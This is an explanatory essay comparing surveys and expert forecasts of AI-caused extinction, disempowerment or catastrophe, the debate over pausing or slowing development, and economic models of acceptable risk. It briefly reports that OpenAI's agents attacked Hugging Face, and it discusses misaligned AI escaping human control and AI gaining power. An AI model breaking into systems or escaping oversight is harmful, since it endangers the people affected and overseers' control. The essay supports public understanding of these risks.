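Disempowerment means that people survive but permanently lose most of their power over their own future. If everyone lived comfortably under machines that nobody could overrule, that would count as a catastrophe in ESPAI but not in LEAP. A pandemic that AI helped cause and that killed a fifth of humanity would count in LEAP, but not in ESPAI if civilisation recovered.

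The same beliefs can therefore lead to different probabilities, depending on the question. Suppose a researcher pictures 100 equally likely futures. In one, AI quickly kills everybody, in two it causes a pandemic from which humanity recovers, and in seven people survive but permanently lose power. The researcher should answer 1% to a question about extinction, 3% to LEAP's question and 8% to ESPAI's.

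Deadlines matter as much, because a 10% chance of extinction within ten years is about 1% a year, while a 10% chance by 2100 is about 0.14% a year. A figure can also change severalfold depending on what the forecast assumes. If a forecaster puts the risk at 10% under rapid progress and 2% otherwise, and gives rapid progress a 20% chance, the overall risk is 0.2 × 10% + 0.8 × 2% = 3.6%.

### Extinction or disempowerment in ESPAI

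The median respondent in ESPAI's 2024 round gave a 10% chance that future AI advances will cause extinction or similarly severe disempowerment, and the mean was 18.3%, as Portfolio reports. Across all 1,489 answers to the three versions of the question, the mean was 18.2%, with 51% of respondents giving at least 10% and 26% giving at least 25%.

A few high answers can pull the mean far above the median. If five researchers answered 0%, 1%, 10%, 25% and 55%, the median would be 10% and the mean 18.2%, as in the survey. Without the highest answer, the mean would be 9%. If the highest answer were 95% instead of 55%, the mean would be 26.2% and the median would still be 10%.

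In 2023 the median was 5% and the mean 16.2%, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). The median doubled in a little over a year, while the mean rose by only two points. The doubling probably exaggerates the change, because people tend to answer such questions in round numbers, which makes the median jump. If 51 people out of 100 say 5% and 49 say 10%, the median is 5%, but it becomes 10% if two people switch from 5% to 10%. In 2023 the share who gave at least 10% was already between 38% and 51%, depending on the question's wording.

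The answers do not show how much of the 10% is extinction and how much is disempowerment, and accounts of the survey often leave out disempowerment. One version of the question in 2023 asked about the next 100 years, and the mean answer was 14.4%. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) calls this figure an "extinction risk", though it may include answers from respondents who think AI will probably never kill everyone but might well end up in charge.

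Estimates also depend a great deal on who is asked. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports how the audience at a Harvard University event on the subject answered a similar question. Before the event, their mean estimate was 50.5%, three times that of the researchers in 2023. People who attend an event on existential risk are likely to be worried about it already, though the question also differed slightly and AI had improved in the meantime.

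### LEAP's forecasts of mass death

In its ninth round LEAP asked about catastrophes that kill over a tenth of humanity within five years, or about 830 million people at today's population. The Forecasting Research Institute reports the median expert's chance of an AI-related catastrophe on this scale:

| AI progress by 2030 | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |
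| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid divided by slow | 12.5 | 5 | 5 |

The institute summarizes the increase in risk as roughly fivefold, which fits the two later dates but not 2030, when the ratio is larger. That makes sense because AI in the slow scenario is still only a capable assistant in 2030 and could hardly have killed 830 million people, but nothing in the scenario prevents it from becoming much more powerful afterwards. Despite this larger ratio, the gap between the scenarios is less than one percentage point in 2030, compared with eight points in 2100.

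Panelists also estimated the chance of a catastrophe from any cause by 2100. Under rapid progress, the median expert put it at 15% and attributed about two-thirds of that risk to AI. Under slow progress, AI's share was about 30%, so if AI's risk is 2%, the total is a little under 7%. Subtracting AI's part leaves very roughly 5% from everything else in both scenarios. The forecasts therefore show little sign that powerful AI would, on balance, make other catastrophes less likely, for instance by stopping pandemics early. Some panelists would object to the subtraction, since they expect AI to play a part in nearly every route to catastrophe.

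The median expert gave a 62% chance of a much smaller disaster, an AI-driven event that causes at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage, by the end of 2050. The median superforecaster gave 70% and the median member of the public 35%. Assuming such an event happens, experts gave a 25% chance that it happens by 2031 and a 50% chance by 2035. Multiplying these by 62% gives overall chances of about 16% and 31%. Forecasters most often expected the cause to be AI errors in critical infrastructure or cyberattacks, followed by military systems.

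One bad train crash can kill 50 people, so the 62% estimate is compatible with almost any view about human extinction. The estimate is still useful because it can later be checked against what happens.

The panel gave all these answers at least a month before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, and its forecasts may have changed since.

### The MIT survey

The highest figures for the next few years come from the MIT AI Risk Initiative. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a three-round Delphi study of 272 experts, held in late 2025. Participants in a Delphi study answer anonymously, read one another's ratings and reasons, and can then revise their answers. The panel included academics, staff of government safety institutes and risk managers at banks, according to MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*.

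The experts considered 24 kinds of risk, from discrimination to cyberattacks, and each expert rated only those in their own field. For each risk, they divided a probability of 100% among five levels of harm by 2030, from negligible to catastrophic. Catastrophic meant, for example, more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or an intangible harm such as a global collapse of democracy. They did this once assuming that nobody adds new safety measures ("business as usual") and once assuming "pragmatic and cost-effective" safety efforts.

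For 18 of the 24 risks, the average chance of catastrophe under business as usual was at least 10%. These are the five risks with the highest average severity:

| Risk | Business as usual | 95% interval | Pragmatic efforts |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI with dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 16.9–26.4% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 15.1–27.5% | 12% |
| Centralisation of power | 18.0% | 12.1–24.8% | 11% |
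| Competition between developers or states | 16.6% | 12.0–21.6% | 7% |
| False information | 12.8% | 8.9–18.1% | 5–10% |

The estimated risk from misaligned AI, the risk closest to the loss-of-control argument, fell from about 17% to 9% with pragmatic efforts. The intervals in the table show uncertainty about the panel's average, and individual experts' estimates varied more widely.

MIT's 21.5% can't be compared directly with LEAP's 1% for 2030, because LEAP's threshold is about 830 times higher in deaths and MIT's can also be met by financial losses, starting at $100 billion. Americans reported nearly $21 billion in cybercrime losses to the FBI in 2025, and five more years at that level would total about $105 billion. If an expert added up losses over the whole period and blamed AI for most of them, ordinary fraud could count as a catastrophe. Saeri and colleagues accept that experts may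 have pictured different kinds of harm, and that the thresholds may not be equivalent. In their summary of the scale, "severe" losses stop at $10 billion and catastrophic ones start at $100 billion, so it is unclear where a $50 billion loss belongs.

The 18 risks also can't be added up to get the chance of at least one catastrophe by 2030, which the experts did not estimate. With a chance of exactly 10% for each risk, the combined chance would be 85% (1 − 0.9¹⁸) if the risks were independent, and 10% if they all had the same cause and happened together. Several of the categories also overlap. For example, an AI system that helps someone make a biological weapon belongs in both of the top two rows.

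People may also choose a field because its dangers worry them, which would raise the figures when each expert rates only that field. The survey also let all the experts choose three top concerns from the full list, which provides a partial check. Weapons and cyberattacks ranked first with only 26.8%. Overreliance on AI ranked eighth by this measure but twentieth by severity.

### What individual researchers said in 2026

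In September 2026 the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, writing that people who build AI "earnestly believe that it could kill us all by the end of the decade". Other researchers then published their own estimates of the risk, and journalists asked sceptics for theirs.

| Person | Estimate | Event | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geoffrey Irving | "About a 50% chance" | "We all die" because of smarter-than-human AI | None |
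| Alex Turner | One in three | AI kills humanity without being told to | Ten years |
| Evan Hubinger | ">10%" | AI kills all humans | "Within the next decade" |
| Neel Nanda | At least 10% | AI leads to human extinction | None |
| Paul Christiano | "Meaningful risk" | "Catastrophic and irreversible loss of control" | "The very near term" |
| Oren Etzioni | "We are very far away" | AI escapes a laboratory and kills millions | None |
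| Toby Walsh | No number; doubts each scenario | AI kills all humans | None |

Irving opens his essay with the 50% estimate, and he explains how he reached it in remarks reported by Glavred's *Угроза полного уничтожения человечества*. A few years ago he concluded that the chance was between 10% and 90% and that he could not narrow it further. He later decided that the honest thing to do was take the middle. He expects his estimate to stay within that range until humanity has either survived or not.

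Turner, who left Google DeepMind in June, gave his one-in-three figure at a conference in New Delhi and added, "It depends on what we do next", according to NDTV's *1 In 3 Chance AI Will Kill Humanity In 10 Years*. He also said he was describing what will happen if companies keep building AI as they do now. If the figure assumes that they will, his overall estimate could be much lower. For example, if there were an even chance that companies change course, and doing so would cut the risk to 5%, the overall risk would be about 19%.

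Hubinger leads alignment science at Anthropic, and CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* quotes his post in full. The decade in his forecast runs to 2036. A summary at the top of the L.A. Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) reads "this decade", which would end about six years sooner, though the article itself has the right wording. Coxon did name the end of the decade but gave no probability, so combining his date with Hubinger's probability would produce a forecast that neither man made.

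Nanda, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, called a 10% risk "ridiculously high" in a video for the nonprofit Palisade Research, according to The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*. His figure and Hubinger's are both lower limits, so either man might think the risk is 15% or 60%.

Christiano, who wrote an influential 2016 paper on AI safety with Dario Amodei, gave no percentage in the statement Chivers (2026) quotes in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*. *The AI Risk Spectrum* lists 46% for him in 2025, but does not specify the event. His statement may not be about the same thing as Irving's, because loss of control need not kill anyone.

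The sceptics' answers are just as hard to compare. Etzioni, the founding chief executive of the Allen Institute for AI, told Broad and Metz, in *AI could possibly end humanity*, that he worried far more about a virus escaping from a laboratory than about an AI escaping from one. His answer would fit an AI risk of one in a million or one in fifty, depending on how dangerous he thinks viruses are. Walsh, a professor of AI in Sydney, argues in CNA's *How would AI kill all humans?* that a superintelligent system would not automatically have the power to carry out its plans. The 2025 list in *The AI Risk Spectrum* does include a very low figure, less than 0.01% for Yann LeCun, a pioneer of the neural networks behind today's AI. The highest figure on the list is 99.9%, from the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy.

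These people are not a representative sample of any group. Palisade Research was looking for insiders with concerns, and reporters look for quotable views on both sides, so an average of their numbers would mostly reflect who was invited to speak.

### Probabilities without past cases

Forecasts of human extinction cannot be tested in the usual way, against a record of past outcomes. Humanity's survival would not disprove a forecast of a 10% chance that AI will destroy it, and nobody would be left to check the forecast if AI did. Heidy Khlaaf, the former OpenAI safety engineer who objects to the lack of quantifiable evidence, told Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers* that scientific claims have to be falsifiable so that they do not become like religious arguments.

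Irving is open that his 50% expresses ignorance, but a newspaper will print it in the same way as a 50% that came from a detailed model. The midpoint of a range also depends on the scale. For a range of 0.1% to 50%, the ordinary midpoint is about 25%, while the geometric midpoint is about 2.2% (√(0.1 × 50)), which is eleven times smaller. The geometric midpoint is often more natural for very unlikely events. Irving avoids this problem because his range is symmetrical around 50%, but most people's ranges are not.

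James Hammitt, who directs the Harvard Center for Risk Analysis, told Broad and Metz that people tolerate familiar risks and fear new ones, as when they worry more about flying than driving. This may inflate the public's estimates of the danger from AI, but it is a weaker reason to doubt estimates from people who work with AI every day and might have become too used to it.

Even agreement between estimates can be misleading. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports the answers of 241 AI models to ESPAI's question, given without web access. The typical answer matched the median surveyed researcher's in 2024. But the models learned from text that people wrote, some of it presumably about these surveys, so the match adds almost no evidence beyond the surveyed researchers' own answers.

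The best argument for still using numbers is that the alternatives are worse. "Meaningful risk" could mean 2% or 40%, and two people who both accept the phrase may disagree completely about what to do. Stating numbers makes that disagreement visible. It also lets people catch some mistakes without any past cases, by checking whether estimates are consistent with each other. For example, extinction can't be more likely than extinction or disempowerment, and an AI catastrophe can't be more likely than a catastrophe from any cause.

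People who refuse to estimate the risk still make decisions that imply an estimate. For example, a government that spends nothing on preventing an AI catastrophe is treating the risk as negligible. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, Gowers (2026) repeats an argument from a fellow mathematician, Jacob Tsimerman, who has founded an institute for AI safety. Tsimerman argues that if mathematicians could reduce the probability of extinction by 0.1 percentage points, they would save more than eight million lives in expectation (0.001 × 8.3 billion). This figure is the same whether the risk starts at 2% or 20%, which helps because nobody knows the starting point. But the argument depends on an estimate of how much an institute's work changes the risk, and there is even less evidence for that than for the risk itself.

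These estimates show how worried a person is and help check whether that person's views are consistent, but they don't measure the risk itself. A difference between 0.1% and 10% in such a survey matters a good deal, though one between 10% and 12% can be ignored.

### What the disagreement implies

In ESPAI's 2024 round, a quarter of respondents put the chance of AI ending or permanently crippling humanity at 1% or less, and another quarter put it at 25% or more. Hanania, in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*, concludes that "the field can't agree on anything", and that an outsider therefore has no consensus to rely on. He is right that the researchers don't agree on a number, but about three-quarters of them gave 1% or more. Few industries would sell a product if most specialists thought it had at least a 1% chance of doing such harm.

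The spread may also exaggerate how differently people think. The argument for loss of control has five premises, and a forecaster who estimates the danger that way has to multiply five probabilities, each of which assumes that the earlier premises hold:

| Probability of each premise | All five hold |
|---|---|
| 40% | 1% |
| 60% | 8% |
| 80% | 33% |

If one person finds each step slightly doubtful and another finds each step fairly likely, their overall estimates will differ by a factor of more than thirty. They could discuss any one step and hardly notice that they disagree. Not everyone reasons this way, and there are other routes to catastrophe, but this is one reason to ask forecasters about the steps as well as the total.

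Differences over steps cannot easily explain the most extreme estimates. LeCun's figure corresponds to odds of about 10,000 to 1 against, and Yampolskiy's to odds of about 1,000 to 1 in favour. To move from LeCun's estimate to Yampolskiy's, a reasonable person would need evidence ten million times as likely to turn up if AI will destroy humanity as if it won't. Both men have had access to much the same research, and it contains no evidence nearly that strong. At least one of them must be far more confident than the evidence justifies, and quite possibly both are.

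If an outsider has no idea which respondent is right and treats each as equally likely to be, the resulting probability is the mean, 18%, rather than the median, 10%, which ignores the extremes. In the group of five, the person who says 55% accounts for 11 of the mean's 18.2 percentage points. The mean is therefore only as trustworthy as the most worried respondents, and anyone who thinks they are less reliable than the others should use a lower figure.

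Disagreement about the chance of catastrophe reflects views on policy as well as on the technology. A reader of Hanania's article notes that some low estimates may already assume that governments will ban or restrict dangerous AI. LEAP's results make this plausible. The median expert gave a 50% chance that the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union will restrict the initial release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. Some panelists who doubted that AI would kill a tenth of humanity said that smaller disasters would lead to protective rules first. In MIT's survey, too, the highest figure fell by nearly half when respondents assumed pragmatic efforts. A 1% estimate that assumes regulation is not an argument against regulation, since the estimate would be higher without it.

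## What experts say about the balance and the pace

Most AI researchers expect human-level AI to do more good than harm, but many also see a real chance of catastrophe. They agree less about how fast to build it. ESPAI's respondents were almost evenly divided in 2023 and 2024 over whether progress should be faster or slower, while a majority in a small October 2026 poll favored slowing down or pausing.

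### Optimists who also see danger

The 2023 ESPAI asked respondents to assume that HLMI will exist one day and to divide 100% probability among five long-run outcomes for humanity. These ranged from "extremely good" to "extremely bad", with human extinction as an example of the worst. For example, a respondent could assign 25%, 35%, 20%, 12% and 8% to the outcomes, from best to worst. That respondent would consider a good outcome three times as likely as a bad one (60% against 20%) but still see an 8% chance of an extremely bad outcome such as extinction.

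Grace and colleagues found that 68% of respondents thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones. Of these optimists, 48% gave at least a 5% chance to extremely bad outcomes, so about a third of all respondents held both views (0.68 × 0.48 = 0.33). Of the pessimists, 59% gave at least a 5% chance to extremely good outcomes. AI Impacts concluded that there are few confident optimists or pessimists.

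The 68% is the share of researchers who gave good outcomes from HLMI more probability than bad ones, not the share who think HLMI is worth the risk. It does not reflect how good or bad the outcomes would be, so someone who gave 55% to "on balance good" and 45% to "extremely bad" would count as an optimist.

Portfolio gives no matching figures for the 2024 round, but 51% of the answers in that round put the chance of extinction or similarly severe disempowerment at 10% or more. If 68% of respondents were still optimists, at least 19% must have held both views, because the two groups add up to 119%. The share of optimists may have fallen, however. The median chance given to an extremely good outcome had already dropped from 20% in 2016 to 10% in 2022 and 2023, while the median for extremely bad outcomes stayed at 5%.

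The Cybernews poll of 103 researchers in October 2026 gave a similar picture. Playtech reports that 48.5% expected AI to have a good long-term effect on humanity and 29.1% a bad one. More than four in ten gave at least a 10% chance of an AI-caused catastrophe this century, according to Alliancy's *L'IA menace-t-elle l'humanité ?*

### Expected importance and expected benefit

LEAP's spring 2026 round had separate questions on how important AI will be and whether its effects will be good. On Nate Silver's scale, the average expert gave a 35% chance that by 2040 AI will rank with electricity (level 8), 24% that it will rank with agriculture (level 9) and 11% that it will rank with the rise of humans (level 10). The remaining 30% covers outcomes less important than electricity. Superforecasters gave nearly the same answers. The scale measures only the size of the effect, so AI that ended most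 disease and AI that ended civilisation could both reach level 10.

The Forecasting Research Institute also asked about AI's effect on the United States over the next 20 years:

| Share who expect | Experts | Superforecasters | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
| A positive effect overall | 57.5% | 69.8% | 42.0% |
| People to become better at solving problems | 72.7% | 69.8% | 48.6% |
| People to become worse at forming meaningful relationships | 68.4% | 50.9% | 66.7% |

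The Pew Research Center asked a similar question in 2025. According to Portfolio, 56% of its AI experts expected a positive effect on the country over 20 years, compared with 17% of American adults. Pew's expert figure is close to LEAP's, but their figures for the public are 25 points apart. The members of the public in LEAP answer questions about AI every month, which may have changed their views, and the two surveys may also have offered different answer choices. Many people have no firm opinion. The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough* reports that in a Reuters/Ipsos poll of 1,277 Americans in September 2026, 39% said AI was having a negative effect on society, 11% said a positive one, and the other half were unsure or did not answer.

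Experts and the public differ more about AI's benefits than about its harms. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) compared the views of 4,260 AI researchers, surveyed in June and July 2024, with those of members of the British public surveyed a year earlier. Fewer than 1% of the researchers thought AI could not have a positive effect on people's lives, while 36% of the public expected no positive effect. Yet both groups chose the same three harms most often: disinformation, the use of data without consent, and cybercrime. Some of the researchers' optimism may arise because people who already expect benefits from AI are more likely to choose to work on it.

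### What researchers worry about most

ESPAI also asks how much concern various scenarios deserve over the next thirty years. These are the shares of respondents who answered "substantial" or "extreme":

| Scenario | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| AI makes it easy to spread false information | 86% | 83% |
| AI manipulates public opinion on a large scale | 79% | 77% |
| Dangerous groups use AI to make powerful tools, such as engineered viruses | 73% | 69–72% |
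| Authoritarian rulers use AI to control their populations | 73% | 69–72% |
| AI worsens economic inequality | 71% | 69–72% |

In 2024, powerful AI with badly set goals came much lower, at 46%, and AI that causes a catastrophe was at 43%. Concern about the leading scenarios fell slightly between the two rounds, but the median estimate of the risk of extinction or disempowerment doubled.

Grace and colleagues point out that a scenario may cause concern because it is likely, would be disastrous, or both, so the ranking doesn't show which dangers researchers consider worst. Fake videos, for example, already exist, so their likelihood isn't in doubt. When MIT's researchers asked risk specialists about severe harm instead, false information ranked only fifth.

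O'Donovan and colleagues asked an open question: "What one thing most worries you about AI?" Only 3.4% of the 3,718 replies named existential risk. Malicious use was the most common answer, at 10.6%, followed by misuse, misinformation and the effect on jobs. In *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, Karanam calls this "a clear corrective to the media hype" about extinction.

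This result is compatible with ESPAI's. If 100 researchers each gave a 95% chance that AI-made falsehoods will damage elections and a 10% chance that AI will cause human extinction, all of them might name falsehoods as their main worry. Existential risk would then get 0% in this survey, while its median estimated probability in ESPAI would be 10%.

The 3.4% for existential risk also depends on how the researchers sorted the replies into 51 categories. "Alignment and control" (4.0%), the loss of human agency (1.0%), superintelligent or sentient systems (2.0%) and unspecified fears about safety (1.6%) were separate categories. Together with existential risk, these make up at most 12%, since one reply could fall into several categories. Combining the categories for the ways people use AI gives nearly 25%. Cybernews offered broader choices, and 20.4% of its respondents chose misaligned AI as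 the biggest danger of the next ten years, though more chose human misuse (37.9%) or structural effects such as concentrated power (28.2%).

Judging by their answers to the open question, most researchers don't rank dangers by multiplying probability by the number of deaths, or don't put much trust in their own probabilities. Ranking dangers that way would put extinction first for anyone who gave it a 10% chance. Other ESPAI answers support this. In 2023, 54% said that one of Stuart Russell's central concerns, that advanced AI will give people exactly what they ask for and not what they want, was very important or among the most important problems in the field. But respondents did not generally think it was more valuable to work on today than other problems in AI.

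Both survey methods are open to reasonable criticism. O'Donovan and colleagues object that asking for one probability hides the variety of researchers' views, and Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* suggests that ESPAI may lean towards alarm. But the question O'Donovan and colleagues asked allowed only one worry, so it hides any others a researcher has. They also go too far when they infer from the answers that researchers see AI as a "normal" technology. In their survey, 51% agreed that AGI is inevitable, and those researchers were more likely than the doubters to name existential risk or alignment (5% against 1%).

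### Faster or slower

ESPAI asked respondents what rate of global AI progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic about humanity's future. Cybernews asked what should happen to the pace of development of the most advanced systems.

| Survey | Faster | Current pace | Slower | Pause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESPAI, October 2023 | 39% | 27% | 35% | Not an option |
| ESPAI, December 2024 | 34% | 29% | 34% | Not an option |
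| Cybernews, October 2026 | At most 19.6% | 25.5% | 39.2% | 15.7% |

The share of ESPAI respondents who preferred slower progress hardly changed between the two rounds, but the share who wanted "much slower" progress rose from 5% to 9%. In the Cybernews poll, 54.9% wanted to slow down or pause, compared with 34% in ESPAI. The poll's small sample cannot explain the whole difference, because the usual margin of error for about 100 people gives a range of 45% to 65%.

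The timing of the surveys probably affected their results. Between the two, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic with a public warning, and the heads of the leading companies called for a slowdown. Cybernews began its poll less than three weeks after that call. But such news may not change opinions much. The share of Americans who told Reuters/Ipsos that AI was harming society rose only from 36% in August to 39% in September.

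The samples also differ, because Cybernews did not limit its poll to people who publish at leading venues. The few who answered may have been following the September news unusually closely.

ESPAI respondents had to assume that any change of speed affects all projects equally. That removes the fear that a rival will get ahead, so it should have made slowing down more attractive and the gap smaller, but fewer people chose to slow down. But "global AI progress" includes tools for reading scans and forecasting floods. A researcher could want those sooner and the most advanced general models later, and so answer "faster" in ESPAI and "slower" in the Cybernews survey. ESPAI also asks which pace would make people most optimistic, not which they would try to impose. These surveys therefore don't show how far researchers have changed their minds since 2024, though asking ESPAI's question again would.

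Answers in public polls also depend heavily on the question asked. The firm Public First surveyed more than 2,000 people in each of six Western countries for Politico in September 2026. According to Irtafax's *Розвиток ШІ хочуть пригальмувати* (2026), 45–51% of respondents in each country wanted to pause work on more powerful systems, and 31–40% wanted to continue. Among Americans who had voted for Donald Trump in 2024, 44% chose a pause and 40% chose to continue. Yet nearly half of the same voters said the United States should not fall behind other countries in AI, even if keeping its lead means taking risks.

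### Stop until someone shows it is safe

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a call to prohibit the development of superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that people can build it safely and controllably, and strong public support for doing so. The signatories include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of the methods behind today's AI.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in California, gives the most pessimistic reasons for stopping development. According to International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*, its co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky and its president, Nate Soares, argue that developers "grow" neural networks without being able to inspect their plans, and that the goals a system learns in training may not last once it can rewrite itself. MIRI's Aaron Scher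 makes a more qualified claim in TVW's *The AI Regulation Debate* (2026). He says that superintelligence built with "our current methods and our current understanding" would go catastrophically wrong, which leaves open whether better methods could make it safe.

Nobody has agreed on what would count as showing safety, so a temporary ban could last indefinitely. Supporters can reply that builders in other dangerous industries already have to show that their products are safe. Neil Thompson, a co-author of the MIT survey, says in GlobeNewswire's *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI* (2026) that people in nuclear power or aviation would not tolerate risks as high as those in the survey. But engineers in those industries have tests and accident records, and for superintelligence both would have to come from weaker systems.

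### Slow down together

Others want to keep developing AI but more slowly, so that research on control and society's defences can catch up. In July 2026, employees of several leading laboratories signed a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". According to Fortune (2026), they wrote that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools to deliberately pace frontier-wide progress", and asked the US government to support an international effort to develop these tools. They did not ask for an immediate slowdown. One signer, Leo Gao of OpenAI, went further and compared an intelligence explosion to a runaway nuclear chain reaction that companies and countries must coordinate to slow. That month, the AI Futures Project proposed delaying superintelligence until 2040, as Axios' *First look* (2026) reports.

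On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a slowdown. In an essay published that weekend, he warned that recursive self-improvement without enough safeguards could outpace people's ability to understand and control AI systems. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI also supported slowing down, according to TimesLIVE's *From hallucinating AI chatbots to wiping out humanity* (2026). Altman had already said in July that companies might have to pace development to give society time to "harden" against new capabilities.

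Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) names the obstacle in its title. Suppose a company scores the possible outcomes from 1 (worst) to 4 (best):

| | Rival slows down | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Company slows down | 3 | 1 |
| Company races | 4 | 2 |

The company scores one point more by racing than by slowing down, whatever its rival does. If the rival reasons the same way, both race and get 2 points each, although each would get 3 if both slowed down. An enforceable agreement to slow down would solve the problem.

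Geoffrey Irving thinks the companies overestimate how far the race is purely a coordination problem, and says they could stop unilaterally, SMARTmania reports. The table supports part of this argument if its scores are adjusted for the danger. Suppose everyone survives if both companies slow down, but the chance of survival is 70% if one races and 50% if both do. Multiplying each score by the chance of survival makes racing against a rival that slows down worth only 2.8, less than the 3 for slowing down too. Racing is still better for a company whose rival races (1.0 against 0.7). The companies would therefore not need enforcement if each trusted the other to slow down. On these invented figures, a company that stopped alone would also raise everybody's chance of survival from 50% to 70%, which is a good reason to stop if it cares about more than winning.

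A chief executive who asks everyone to slow down gives up nothing until the others agree. According to TVW, some sceptics also suspect that rules based on fear of catastrophe would favour the largest companies over smaller competitors. That is a reason to look closely at the terms of an agreement, but it is a weaker objection to the July letter, which came from employees and asked for tools that would apply to the largest companies too.

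### Continue with safeguards

Researchers agree more about safety research than about speed. In ESPAI's 2024 round, 72% wanted society to prioritize safety research more, compared with 49% in 2016. Only 34% preferred slower progress, so at least 38% wanted more priority for safety research but not slower progress. O'Donovan and colleagues cite a survey of 475 members of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence in which 77% prioritized designing systems with an acceptable balance of risk and benefit over pursuing AGI directly.

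Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor hold this position because they expect AI's effects to arrive gradually enough for companies and governments to respond, and fear that drastic measures would themselves do harm. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, considers "capture and centralized control of AI" the biggest danger because he expects AI to filter most of the information people receive. A slowdown that left a few approved companies in charge could increase that danger.

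Some people who fear that AI could cause human extinction still work at AI companies. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, who puts the risk at 10% or more, says he would leave if he did not believe his work directly reduced it. Jeffrey Ladish left Anthropic because he thinks AI needs real government oversight. Nanda's reasoning depends on whether safety work reduces the danger more than it adds to it by helping the company build its next system sooner, and someone inside a company is not well placed to judge that impartially.

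### Accelerate

President Trump emphasises beating China. He has signed orders to limit regulation by the states, and prefers a voluntary arrangement in which developers let US intelligence agencies examine advanced models before release. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) quotes the administration's case against slowing down: "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause."

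This is a strong argument against an American pause that China ignores, but not against an agreement that both countries could check. The signers of the July letter want the tools for such an agreement, and an administration that expects China to cheat has good reason to want them too. The argument becomes much stronger if verification proves impossible, but even then it shows only that a Chinese lead would be bad, not that it would be worse than losing control of an American system.

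The Institute for Security and Technology's *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026) reports on *AI and the Future of National Security*, a survey published on 2 September 2026. Most of the national security experts who took part put the risk of an AI-caused catastrophe at or above the level they would accept for the sake of American leadership. That majority includes people who consider the risk only just acceptable. The respondents included former under secretaries and retired generals and admirals. The survey was supported by the Future of Life Institute, which had called for the prohibition a year earlier.

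## Calculating whether the risk is worth taking

Economists and philosophers have built formal models of whether human-level AI is worth a risk of extinction. The highest acceptable risk ranges from near zero to 97% depending on the assumptions, so the models are more useful for identifying which assumptions matter than for settling the question.

### Expected value and risk aversion

The expected value of a gamble is the sum of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. Suppose someone with 40 years left can toss a coin, living another 80 years on heads and dying at once on tails. The expected value is 0.5 × 80 + 0.5 × 0 = 40 years, the same as refusing. Yet the philosopher Nick Bostrom points out in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) that few people would take such a bet.

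People who refuse are risk-averse, meaning that each extra year is worth less to them the more years they already have. Economists usually represent this by replacing an amount *x* with its utility, *x*^(1−*γ*)/(1 − *γ*), where *γ* is the coefficient of risk aversion. If *γ* is 0.26, which Bostrom takes from studies of how people value length of life, a gamble that would double a person's remaining years is worth taking only if they have at least a 60% chance of surviving it.

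The same formula applies to money, usually with a higher coefficient. When *γ* is 1, the formula becomes a logarithm and every doubling of income adds the same benefit. When *γ* is 2, each doubling adds half as much as the one before.

### Jones's model of growth and extinction

Charles Jones, an economist at Stanford University, applied this to AI in *The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones, 2023). In his model, society chooses how many years, *T*, to run a powerful AI. During that time, consumption per person grows at a rate *g*, and there is a probability *d* of human extinction each year.

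The answer depends on *v*, the value of a year of life measured in years of consumption. Jones starts from the usual American figure of about $10 million for the life of a 40-year-old with 40 years left, or $250,000 a year. Average consumption is about $40,000, so *v* is roughly 6. Running the AI for one more year costs *d* × *v* in expected lost life and gains *g* in extra consumption. As people get richer, life becomes more valuable compared with further consumption, and the best time to stop is when

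*v* = *g*/*d*.

With growth of 10% and a yearly extinction risk of 1%, society should stop when *v* reaches 10. Under logarithmic utility, *v* rises by one each time consumption grows 2.72-fold, so consumption must grow 55-fold (2.72⁴) for *v* to rise from 6 to 10. That takes 40 years at 10% a year, and the chance of extinction during that time is 1 − *e*^(−0.4), or 33%.

If *γ* is 2, *v* equals 7*c* − 1, where *c* is consumption as a multiple of today's. It reaches 10 when *c* is 11/7, or 1.57, which takes only 4.5 years and brings a 4% risk. These figures match the paper's:

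| Risk aversion (*γ*) | Final consumption | Years of running AI | Total extinction risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (logarithmic) | 55 times today's | 40 | 33% |
| 2 | 1.57 times | 4.5 | 4% |
| 3 | 1.27 times | 2.4 | 2% |

The results differ so much because utility has an upper limit when *γ* is above 1. With *γ* at 2, a year of life today has a utility of 6, and infinite wealth would raise it only to 7. Risking everything for such a limited gain makes little sense unless the risk is small.

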